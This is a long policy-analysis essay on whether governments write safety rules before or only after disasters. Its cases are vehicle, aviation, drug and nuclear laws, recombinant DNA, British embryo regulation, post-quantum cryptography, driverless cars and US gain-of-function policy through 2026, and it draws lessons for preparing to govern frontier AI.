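The car and aviation laws owed more to earlier work. A 1964 law had already required safety standards for cars bought by the federal government. The 1966 Act required officials to base their first general standards on existing ones and gave them less than five months, which would have made little sense if they had been starting from nothing. In aviation, a presidential adviser began studying air traffic in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon collision, and recommended an independent agency in 1957. In May 1958, the day after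 the second collision of that spring, a senator introduced a bill to create the agency, and the bill became law three months later.

The nuclear reforms are harder to classify. Regulators wrote much of the action plan after the accident, drawing on several inquiries into it. But a 1975 federal study had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so better preparation was possible.

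Prepared response therefore fits the 1958 aviation law and the car law best. It only partly explains the two drug laws, because important provisions of both were written after the triggering event. None of these cases fits the extreme version of crisis response, in which legislators start with nothing.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

Scholars commonly say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). An FDA history likewise says that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time a public health bill reached a president only after a disaster. But people remember these laws partly because of the disasters. "Crisis" is also defined so loosely that almost any law will turn out to have followed one. The definition includes Nader's book, which the 2007 paper says only "purportedly" led to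 car safety rules.

Suppose experts issue credible warnings about 100 technologies. Forty get safety laws without a disaster, 20 have a disaster and then get a law, 10 have a disaster but get no law, and 30 have neither. Someone who studies the famous cases will see only the 20 that had a disaster and then a law, and conclude that laws pass only after disasters. In the full set, only a third of the laws followed a disaster, and a disaster raised the chance of a law from 57% (40 of 70) to 67% (20 of 30). These numbers are invented, but the table doesn't rule out a similar pattern.

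The drug cases include examples of both missing groups. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Campbell pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people, and that medicines containing radium had poisoned others. Those harms had not been enough to get the 1933 bill passed. FDA Consumer also describes three laws on pesticides, food additives and colourings, passed between 1954 and 1960, that resulted from a two-year congressional inquiry. An FDA commissioner had raised the problem with a congressman in 1949, and the account mentions no disaster. Congress therefore did act, apparently without a disaster, but it took five to eleven years, no faster than the 1938 Act.

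AI Impacts' list has the same selection problem. It consists of events that activists used to argue for new policies, so it leaves out quiet reforms. Only one of its twelve entries, the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, is explicitly described as leading to no significant policy change.

Some of the lags also look longer because the technology spread slowly. There were few cars in 1900 and few airline passengers in 1926, and a government that waits while hardly anyone uses a product has not necessarily neglected it. A better measure would start when enough people were exposed for a rule to prevent serious harm. On that measure, the delay for cars would still be long, but the 1926 aviation law might count as early. The elixir did harm much faster, with doctors reporting deaths within about six weeks of the first shipments. Frontier models can reach millions of people within days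 of release, so the time governments had to deal with cars is a poor guide to how long they will have with AI.

The date of the first warning is even easier to change. For the 1962 amendments, the lag is three years from the start of Kefauver's hearings, about two from the reports of nerve damage and eleven months from Lenz's warning about birth defects. For cars, counting from the 1956 hearings instead of DeHaven's study cuts the lag from 24 years to ten. The 1938 lag grows from five years to eleven if counted from *Your Money's Worth*, a 1927 book that Cavers credits with helping to alert the public to the old law's defects. A historian who knows what happened later can nearly always find an earlier warning, and warnings about harms that never happened tend to drop out of the record.

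### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would choose technologies by a rule that ignores what happened later, such as including every technology that an official scientific body warned about between 1900 and 1980. It would date all the warnings the same way, record how many people were exposed each year, and note every serious accident, including those that changed nothing. It would also include technologies that still have no safety law, because leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short.

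With such data, a researcher could estimate *p*, the chance that a technology without a safety law gets one in a given year:

*p = a + bY + cD + eDP*

Here *a* is a baseline and *Y* is the number of years since the first warning. *D* is 1 if a disaster has happened within the past two years, *P* is 1 if a usable draft already existed, and each is otherwise 0. Under steady maturation, *b* should be positive. Under crisis response, *c* should be large, and under prepared response, *e* should be large. To test for erosion, researchers would have to count separately the laws that governments later weakened or repealed, and compare drafts with the final laws.

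No published study appears to have a sample like this covering a broad range of technologies. Birkland's research comes closer than a collection of famous laws because he starts with disasters, including those that changed little, but it misses laws that passed without a disaster. In 2013, the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. That suggests regulators have seldom acted on warnings that proved baseless. It does not show how often they act on sound warnings in time, because the review started from complaints about overreaction, so rules that worked quietly fell outside its scope.

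## When have governments prepared before serious harm occurred?

Histories of regulation mostly cover disasters, but the best evidence that governments can prepare gradually comes from less dramatic cases. American biologists and officials wrote safety rules for gene-splicing before it had hurt anyone. Britain began licensing embryo research without a disaster forcing it to act. Cryptographers have agreed on defences against quantum computers powerful enough to break current encryption, which nobody has built yet. Automated vehicles are also a useful case because they arrived years later than governments expected, and Britain and the United States used the extra years differently.

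### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In June 1973, researchers at a conference worried that bacteria altered in this way might spread disease, and two of them wrote a public letter about it. In April 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg took up the problem. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the committee's three recommendations: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international meeting.

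The committee published its request in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH set up its advisory committee that October. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

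The NIH issued those guidelines in June 1976, three years after scientists first raised concerns. The guidelines graded experiments by estimated danger, required stronger containment for the riskier ones and prohibited a few altogether. A laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH funding. Congress considered legislation but never passed it, so private companies did not have to follow the guidelines.

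Scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but the public wanted a say. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research entirely. A ban would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) also reports that the NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

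The NIH took longer than it should have to relax the rules. The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends scheduled reviews, which would have helped. Even so, one later assessment put the total loss at no more than two or three years of research. If that is right, acting early on weak evidence did fairly little harm, because the NIH could undo the rules once it knew more.

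The case has two weaknesses as a model. The danger never materialised, so nobody can say whether the guidelines prevented anything. The timing was also lucky. Stanford University filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the technique's inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, a voluntary pause would have meant asking companies and their investors to give up money. The NIH's later attempts to manage research on dangerous pathogens were much more contentious.

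### Embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, and Parliament passed the Act on 1 November 1990. The twelve-year gap between the birth and the Act, which Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* also highlights, is longer than most of the lags for medicines and aviation.

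In July 1984, Warnock's committee recommended a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, although some members dissented from parts of the report. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) explain that the 1990 Act followed consideration of that report. The 1990 Act banned creating or keeping embryos outside the body without a licence, and it banned some activities outright, such as keeping an embryo for research beyond 14 days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed clinics and researchers since 1991.

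In 1985, during the six years between the report and the Act, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which tested the system before Parliament made it compulsory. Parliament could also have banned embryo research during the delay. A bill to do so won a large majority at an early vote in the House of Commons in 1985 but ran out of time. Scientists and patients used the following years to make the case for the research, and in 1990 Parliament chose licensing.

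Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority is good evidence that a government can build a lasting regulator without a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that governments prepare for catastrophes, because Parliament was mostly settling a moral question. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* argues that the regulator's main purpose is to maintain respect for the human embryo, and that protecting patients is secondary. Moral disagreement about embryos was already intense in 1984 and didn't need an accident to sustain it. A technical risk that few voters understand is less likely to provoke such sustained disagreement.

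Under the licensing system, implanting a gene-edited embryo was already a crime in Britain when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Researchers broadly agreed that nobody should attempt this yet, but, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts, that consensus had no binding rules behind it, and China made the practice a crime only afterwards.

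### Post-quantum cryptography

Banks, messaging services and governments protect data with encryption based on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Forecasts of when someone will build one vary by decades, so officials have had to prepare without knowing how long they have, as they must with advanced AI.

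In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements for encryption methods that future quantum computers could break. It accepted 69 entries and let anyone try to break them over several rounds. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, almost eight years after the call. A rushed process might have standardised an insecure method, so the extra time improved the result.

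An uncertain date didn't lead to complacency partly because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The quantum-computing researcher Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some secrets will leak if

*x + y > z*

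For example, a hospital that must protect its records for 15 years and needs eight years to change its systems is already late if a quantum computer that can break its encryption is 22 years away. So even people who thought such a computer was decades away had a reason to start at once. Governments also need time to pass AI laws and train testers, but AI policy usually has no equivalent of the 15 years for which the records must stay protected. A forecast that advanced AI is far off therefore more easily becomes a reason to wait.

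Standards only protect people once organisations adopt them. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum encryption. This change was relatively easy because a few browser makers and network companies could make it through routine updates. Websites had then barely begun to adopt post-quantum digital signatures, which prove that a site or a piece of software is genuine. Organisations also have to find old encryption in payment systems and industrial machines, some of which will need new hardware. In 2022 the White House set a goal of moving most federal systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. In 2026 the technical design was largely finished, but much of the migration remained to be done.

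This kind of foresight is unusual in computer security. The GW Regulatory Studies Center gives the more typical example of the Morris worm, a program that brought down about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours in 1988. The first computer emergency response team was formed after the incident.

### What Britain and the United States did while driverless cars were late

In November 2017 Britain's chancellor, Philip Hammond, said he expected fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021, which was too early by at least five years. Carmakers and technology companies made similar forecasts that were also too early, and the delay gave both countries time they had not planned on.

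Britain gave the job to the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law, and its Scottish counterpart. They started in 2018, held three rounds of consultation and reported in January 2022. Their central proposal was that when a car drives itself, the company behind the system should be responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat should not be prosecuted for it. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, adopted this approach. If driverless cars had arrived on Hammond's schedule, they would have come before both the final report and the Act. This is the clearest case in this section of a technology's late arrival leaving a government better prepared.

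Implementation of the Act has been slow. Ministers first hoped for cars without safety drivers as soon as 2026, but the government later moved the target to the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* (2025). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describe the state of the Act's main parts in 2026 as follows.

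| Part of the British system | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for driverless taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May |
| Ban on marketing driver-assistance systems as "self-driving" | Regulations made, in force from 7 January 2027 |
| Safety principles for judging whether a car can drive itself | Ten draft principles, consultation closed on 9 September |
| Authorisation of self-driving vehicles | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

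Companies have not rushed to use the driverless permit process, which is already in operation. When Uber and the British firm Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, no operator there had completed even the first stage, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and Wayve had instead licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs, which legally need a driver. The Uber cars still had safety drivers in November, when London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, questioned whether the rules were ready for a large launch. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* notes that the city's transport authority can accept or refuse a driverless service but cannot license it or manage how it operates.

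In the United States, the House of Representatives passed an automated-vehicle bill in September 2017, but the Senate never passed its own version. Congress was still trying to pass a law in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) explains that a new SELF DRIVE Act would have set safety standards, overridden state laws on automated vehicles and allowed cars without steering wheels. The bill cleared a subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, who had sponsored it with a Republican colleague, withdrew her support and voted against it. Committee members disagreed about, among other things, how far federal law should override state law and whether legislators had enough safety data.

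*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a separate highway bill included the first federal framework for automated trucks. Despite that title, only a House committee had approved the bill, and the full House never voted on it. Land Line expected negotiations to pass to the new Congress in January 2027, possibly starting from scratch (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, 2026). The national strategy that the Department of Transportation published in September 2026 created no binding duties.

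Self-driving cars were still regulated without a dedicated federal law. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes, and it can oversee recalls. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* notes that more than half the states have their own laws, though some are strict and others offer few protections. In November 2026 California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a similar fault, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

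American rules have tended to follow such incidents. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, which Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes as an attempt to deal with mishaps. California passed a law on 30 September after complaints that driverless cars were blocking ambulances and firefighters. Most of its duties don't begin until July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

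Britain therefore has the more complete design, but California has made fuller use of its power to intervene. Britain also had an easier task, because its officials could watch problems appear elsewhere before any fully driverless service opened in London. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The first country to face advanced AI will have no earlier example to learn from, and other countries may have little time to learn from the first.

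What the law already allowed may also explain part of the difference. In Britain, companies needed new legislation before they could run a commercial service without a driver, so they had a reason to help Parliament pass it. In much of the United States, they could already do so under state rules. They still wanted a federal law, especially one that overrode the stricter states' rules, but they could operate without it.

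### The conditions for preparing without a disaster

These successes don't look much like the even, year-by-year growth that steady maturation predicts. The embryo and DNA cases both began when scientists demonstrated a new ability, which resembles a capability shock in AI. Deliberate work then produced rules in three years for DNA and twelve for embryos. NIST's standards and Britain's vehicle law fit steady maturation better, although both also came from deliberate projects. The table compares the circumstances.

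| Case | Who controlled the technology | Who had to agree | Gain from moving first | Who was charged with preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | University laboratories, many dependent on NIH money | A small research community and its main funder | Scientific credit, with large profits still some years away | NIH advisory committee |
| Embryo research, Britain | Clinics and laboratories in one country | Parliament | Modest | Warnock's committee, then a regulator |
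| Post-quantum cryptography | Makers of software and equipment | NIST for the standards, thousands of organisations for the migration | Early movers protect themselves and harm no one | NIST |
| Automated vehicles, Britain | Companies that needed legal permission | Parliament and ministers | Investment and jobs | Law Commissions, then a government programme |
| Automated vehicles, United States | Companies, often with state permission | Both houses of Congress, amid disputes with states and unions | Market share, and investment for cities and states | No single body for the whole framework |
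| Frontier AI | A few private companies | Those companies and at least the American and Chinese governments | Very large for companies and possibly for states | Public institutes for testing, with responsibility for the rest divided |

Five past cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and their circumstances overlap. The two vehicle cases come closest to a controlled comparison because the technology and many of the companies were the same. The biggest difference was that Britain assigned one body to design a complete system and then assigned the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* to put it into practice. That programme involves seven departments and agencies, and its tasks include writing the detailed rules and building a team to investigate incidents. However, a British government with a majority can also pass a bill far more easily than Congress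 can, so these assignments alone do not explain the result.

Frontier AI clearly meets one condition, which is that few companies can build the most capable models. A voluntary pause is much more likely to hold when few laboratories have to keep it. If each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is about 90% with ten laboratories but only about 5% with 300. In the case of the gene-edited babies, it took only one scientist willing to go against the rest of the field.

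Rivalry can cancel that advantage. If five companies each have an 80% chance of holding back, all five do so only about a third of the time, and the real figure could be lower because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. Berg's colleagues gave up months of work, whereas an AI company that pauses could lose customers and investors to its competitors. Governments face similar pressure. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes countries as racing for strategic advantage while voluntary commitments remain non-binding. When a committee in Washington, D.C., rejected a bill to allow robotaxis, one supporter worried that Maryland or Virginia would take the lead.

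Governments also lack the leverage over frontier developers that the NIH had over biologists. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but private investors and customers fund most frontier models. To get the same compliance, a government would generally need to pass a statute, which would mean overcoming the kind of legislative disputes that have blocked American vehicle bills.

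Some preparation for AI is more like replacing encryption than agreeing to a moratorium. A government can train testers, draft emergency powers or help hospitals keep working through an AI failure without asking any rival to slow down, and it benefits even if other countries do nothing. Extra years are most likely to help with this kind of work, if someone is assigned to do it. Limits on how companies develop their models require much more agreement, and the successes above give less reason to expect that time alone would produce it.

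## What has the long dispute over gain-of-function research produced?

Gain-of-function research alters viruses, bacteria or toxins in ways that can make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Scientists do it to predict how a germ might evolve and to design vaccines before an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The risk is that an altered germ escapes from a laboratory or someone uses the published method to make a weapon.

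If governments become steadily better prepared for any risk over time, they should have done so for gain-of-function research. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that needed review beforehand. Experts stayed involved for the next two decades, and much of the work depended on a single funder, the NIH, which had already used its grants to enforce the rules on recombinant DNA after Asilomar. Yet in November 2026 the United States still had no instructions for carrying out its latest policy.

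### From bird flu to the 2017 framework

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work with a hybrid virus, and the NIH had helped fund both projects. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work on 20 January 2012, and it lasted a year. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

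The White House issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, about six months after the Malta talk. It told funding agencies to check their projects against a list of 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Officials could act that quickly because the advisory board had published a proposed oversight scheme in 2007, and Fink's committee had supplied much of the list. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. That month officials also published draft requirements for universities, which they made final in September 2014 without a new event prompting them.

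Accidents at federal laboratories prompted the next change. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July, workers found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but in October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let about half of them resume.

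The government used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, but experts still disagreed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory worked on dangerous, transmissible flu. Fouchier replied with an estimate of less than once in billions of years. A few more years of safe operation cannot settle this disagreement, because under either estimate any one laboratory would probably go decades without causing a pandemic.

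In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the White House published guidance for reviewing the riskiest projects. The health department adopted it that December and lifted the funding pause, which had lasted 38 months. Under the new framework, a departmental committee examined any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen.

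By January 2023 the committee had examined three projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". The committee saw only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, so there may have been few dangerous projects, or the agencies may have referred too few. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the committee met in private and did not name its members.

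### What COVID-19 changed

The NIH had funded bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance, and judged that the project did not need the committee's review. In October 2021 the agency told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original. It also said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the viruses in these studies as only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19.

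Nobody has established that the pandemic began in a laboratory. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that America's National Intelligence Council thought a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence. The Los Angeles Times column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) argues that evidence for a natural origin has kept growing and that no scientific evidence of a leak has emerged. Suspicion of a leak still changed policy. *Science* attributes the 2024 rules to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies.

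Those rules came slowly. The advisory board began reviewing the 2017 framework in January 2020, put the work aside during the pandemic and finished in early 2023. The White House released the new policy in May 2024, more than four years after the outbreak. Congress and regulators had usually acted within 14 months of the older disasters. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities another year to prepare.

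Under the 2024 policy, researchers had to sort their projects into two categories, one for risky work on listed agents and a more serious one for work that could make a pathogen a pandemic threat. NIH planned to require researchers to get its approval for a risk assessment and a safety plan before going ahead with either kind. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that university committees would have to check substantially more projects. But the policy was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch, who had criticised the government's approach for years, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, but complained that the public would learn little about the projects under review.

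### The order of May 2025 and the wait that followed

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days after the order, the NIH withdrew the notice implementing the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already written procedures to comply with the policy.

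The NIH imposed a freeze instead of a review system. From 7 May it accepted no new applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. In June it ended funding for such work in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy took effect, according to a University of Maine notice. Researchers had 13 days to report any affected project that the agency had missed, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

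The NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is odd that it made up so much of a list of pandemic risks. The binding law on dangerous germs stayed in force throughout. Under it, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer listed agents and toxins, but it does not assess whether an experiment is worth its risk. The freeze was tougher on the 40 projects than any earlier rule, but there was no settled procedure for clearing a project stopped by mistake.

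The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July, about eleven months late. Scientists had complained in May 2025 that the order's wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. According to the Chinese report, the finished policy largely keeps that wording, and scientists made the same complaint about it. The extra eleven months therefore did little to resolve that complaint.

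### What the 2026 policy prohibits and how it works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research on a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules;
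2. weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or better able to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 flu virus.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A separate rule bars federal funding for research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and people of concern.

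Work that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still be funded after several checks. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the project might qualify. A university committee of at least five people assesses the risks and benefits of any project that might, and a designated official certifies the application. If an agency wants to fund the project, a single review body for the whole government recommends whether it should, normally within 90 days, and the agency makes the final decision. Researchers cannot make a prohibited experiment acceptable by adding a safety plan, so they have to change the experiment until it no longer falls under the ban.

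A researcher whose project unexpectedly seems to cross the line must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Enforcement works mostly through money. A laboratory that violates the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. Grant terms will also make compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false certification could lead to a lawsuit. The review body may audit up to 25% of researchers' "no" declarations each year. At that rate, a laboratory that wrongly answered "no" on one project a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). The actual rate may be much lower, since the NIH alone handles tens of thousands of applications a year.

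### Who objects, and to what

The boundary between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" decides whether a project is banned or only reviewed, but the policy doesn't put a number on either. Suppose a team grows tuberculosis bacteria alongside a new drug to learn how resistance develops. The third outcome plainly covers drug resistance. The team then has to judge how likely resistance is and whether a resistant strain could seriously harm society, and it could lose five years of funding if it judges wrong. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible benefits for medicine, so the ban is less absolute than it first appears.

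Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suspects the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that banning broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap the new review body fills and who chooses its members.

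The policy's definitions support the critics who call it unclear, though the government disagrees. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with a single clear standard. But RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous, which they would hardly need if the standard were already clear.

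Some biosafety advocates are much happier with the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and the decision to place responsibility on the lead researcher, who knows the experiment best. He also traces most of the seven categories to Fink's 2004 report. If he is right, the government took 22 years to stop funding experiments that the report had listed as needing review.

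Wain-Hobson's dispute with other scientists is mainly about benefits. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin, a virologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk, argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs gain-of-function research to detect, prevent and treat potentially pandemic diseases. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replies that they confuse ordinary studies of how genes affect germs with experiments that make germs more dangerous, and he challenges them to name a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from the dangerous kind. That is a fair question to ask of any single project, but a lack of past products doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. Knowing which mutations matter can help scientists monitor wild viruses even if it doesn't lead to a product.

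### What has happened since August 2026

The policy's deadlines run from 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed instructions, although another passage gives them 180 days for implementation guidance. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, found that the policy is also inconsistent about who needs a review committee. One section requires a committee only at universities that propose or support federally funded work that might qualify as dangerous, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up these committees.

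In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes still showed no NIH instructions for the policy, and the school advised researchers to keep watching for guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until the instructions exist. Some will have been on hold for more than 16 months. On 18 November, a day after the instructions were due, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote to *Nature* asking it to investigate who had written a 2020 paper that argued for a natural origin of COVID-19, according to the Los Angeles Times column.

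Related rules have moved faster. On 13 November the NIH issued instructions for a new policy on synthetic DNA, made-to-order genetic material that someone could use to build a virus. From 13 July 2027, federally funded laboratories must buy it only from suppliers that follow the screening policy, according to Harvard's list. The May 2025 order had also called for that revision, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In August the NIH also proposed replacing its rules on recombinant DNA, which date from 1976, with a policy covering all biological hazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency wants to extend oversight while removing red tape for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the NIH had not issued a final version by late November.

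### What caused each step

The table lists the most direct cause of each step. Some of these are judgement calls, especially for 2024, when a pandemic of disputed origin coincided with a scandal over American funding in Wuhan.

| Step | Most direct cause | What earlier work contributed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012: researchers' voluntary pause | Scandal over the H5N1 papers | Little |
| March 2012 and February 2013: first federal reviews | The same scandal | Fink's list (2004) and the advisory board's proposal (2007) |
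| September 2014: duties for universities | Elapsed time | The 2012 policy and a 2013 draft |
| October 2014: funding pause | Accidents at federal laboratories | Three years of debate about H5N1 |
| 2017: review framework | Elapsed time, during a pause that accidents had caused | The risk study and the board's 2016 advice |
| May 2024: new policy | The pandemic and the Wuhan scandal | The board's 2023 recommendations |
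| May 2025: Executive Order 14292 | Change of government | Experiment categories from earlier policies |
| July 2026: funding ban | Change of government | The order's wording and, through it, Fink's categories |

Only two steps resulted directly from the passage of time, and each completed work that a scandal or an accident had started. This gives little support to steady maturation. The record fits prepared response better, because officials repeatedly used lists and drafts that already existed. The clearest example is the 2012 policy, when a proposal that had gone unused for five years shaped federal rules within months of a public row.

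The last two steps don't fit as neatly. The 2024 policy became obsolete in 2025, the day before it began, because a new administration wanted something tougher, not because of a laboratory accident. The Economist reports that Bhattacharya has said he wants to ensure "a Wuhan situation never happens again". Wain-Hobson, who considers the 2024 policy weak, also attributes the change to new leadership at the NIH. The pandemic therefore led to a moderate policy after four years and a prohibition after six, and an election decided which one survived. That is a reason for caution about counting on extra years, because a longer wait gives specialists more time to prepare but also gives voters more chances to replace the officials who would use their work.

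Temporary measures also lasted longer than intended. Between January 2012 and November 2026, the researchers' pause lasted 12 months, the first funding pause 38 months and the latest freeze at least 18 months. Some kind of halt was in force for more than a third of the period, though each covered different work. Officials stopped research within days or weeks but took years to agree on how to restart it.

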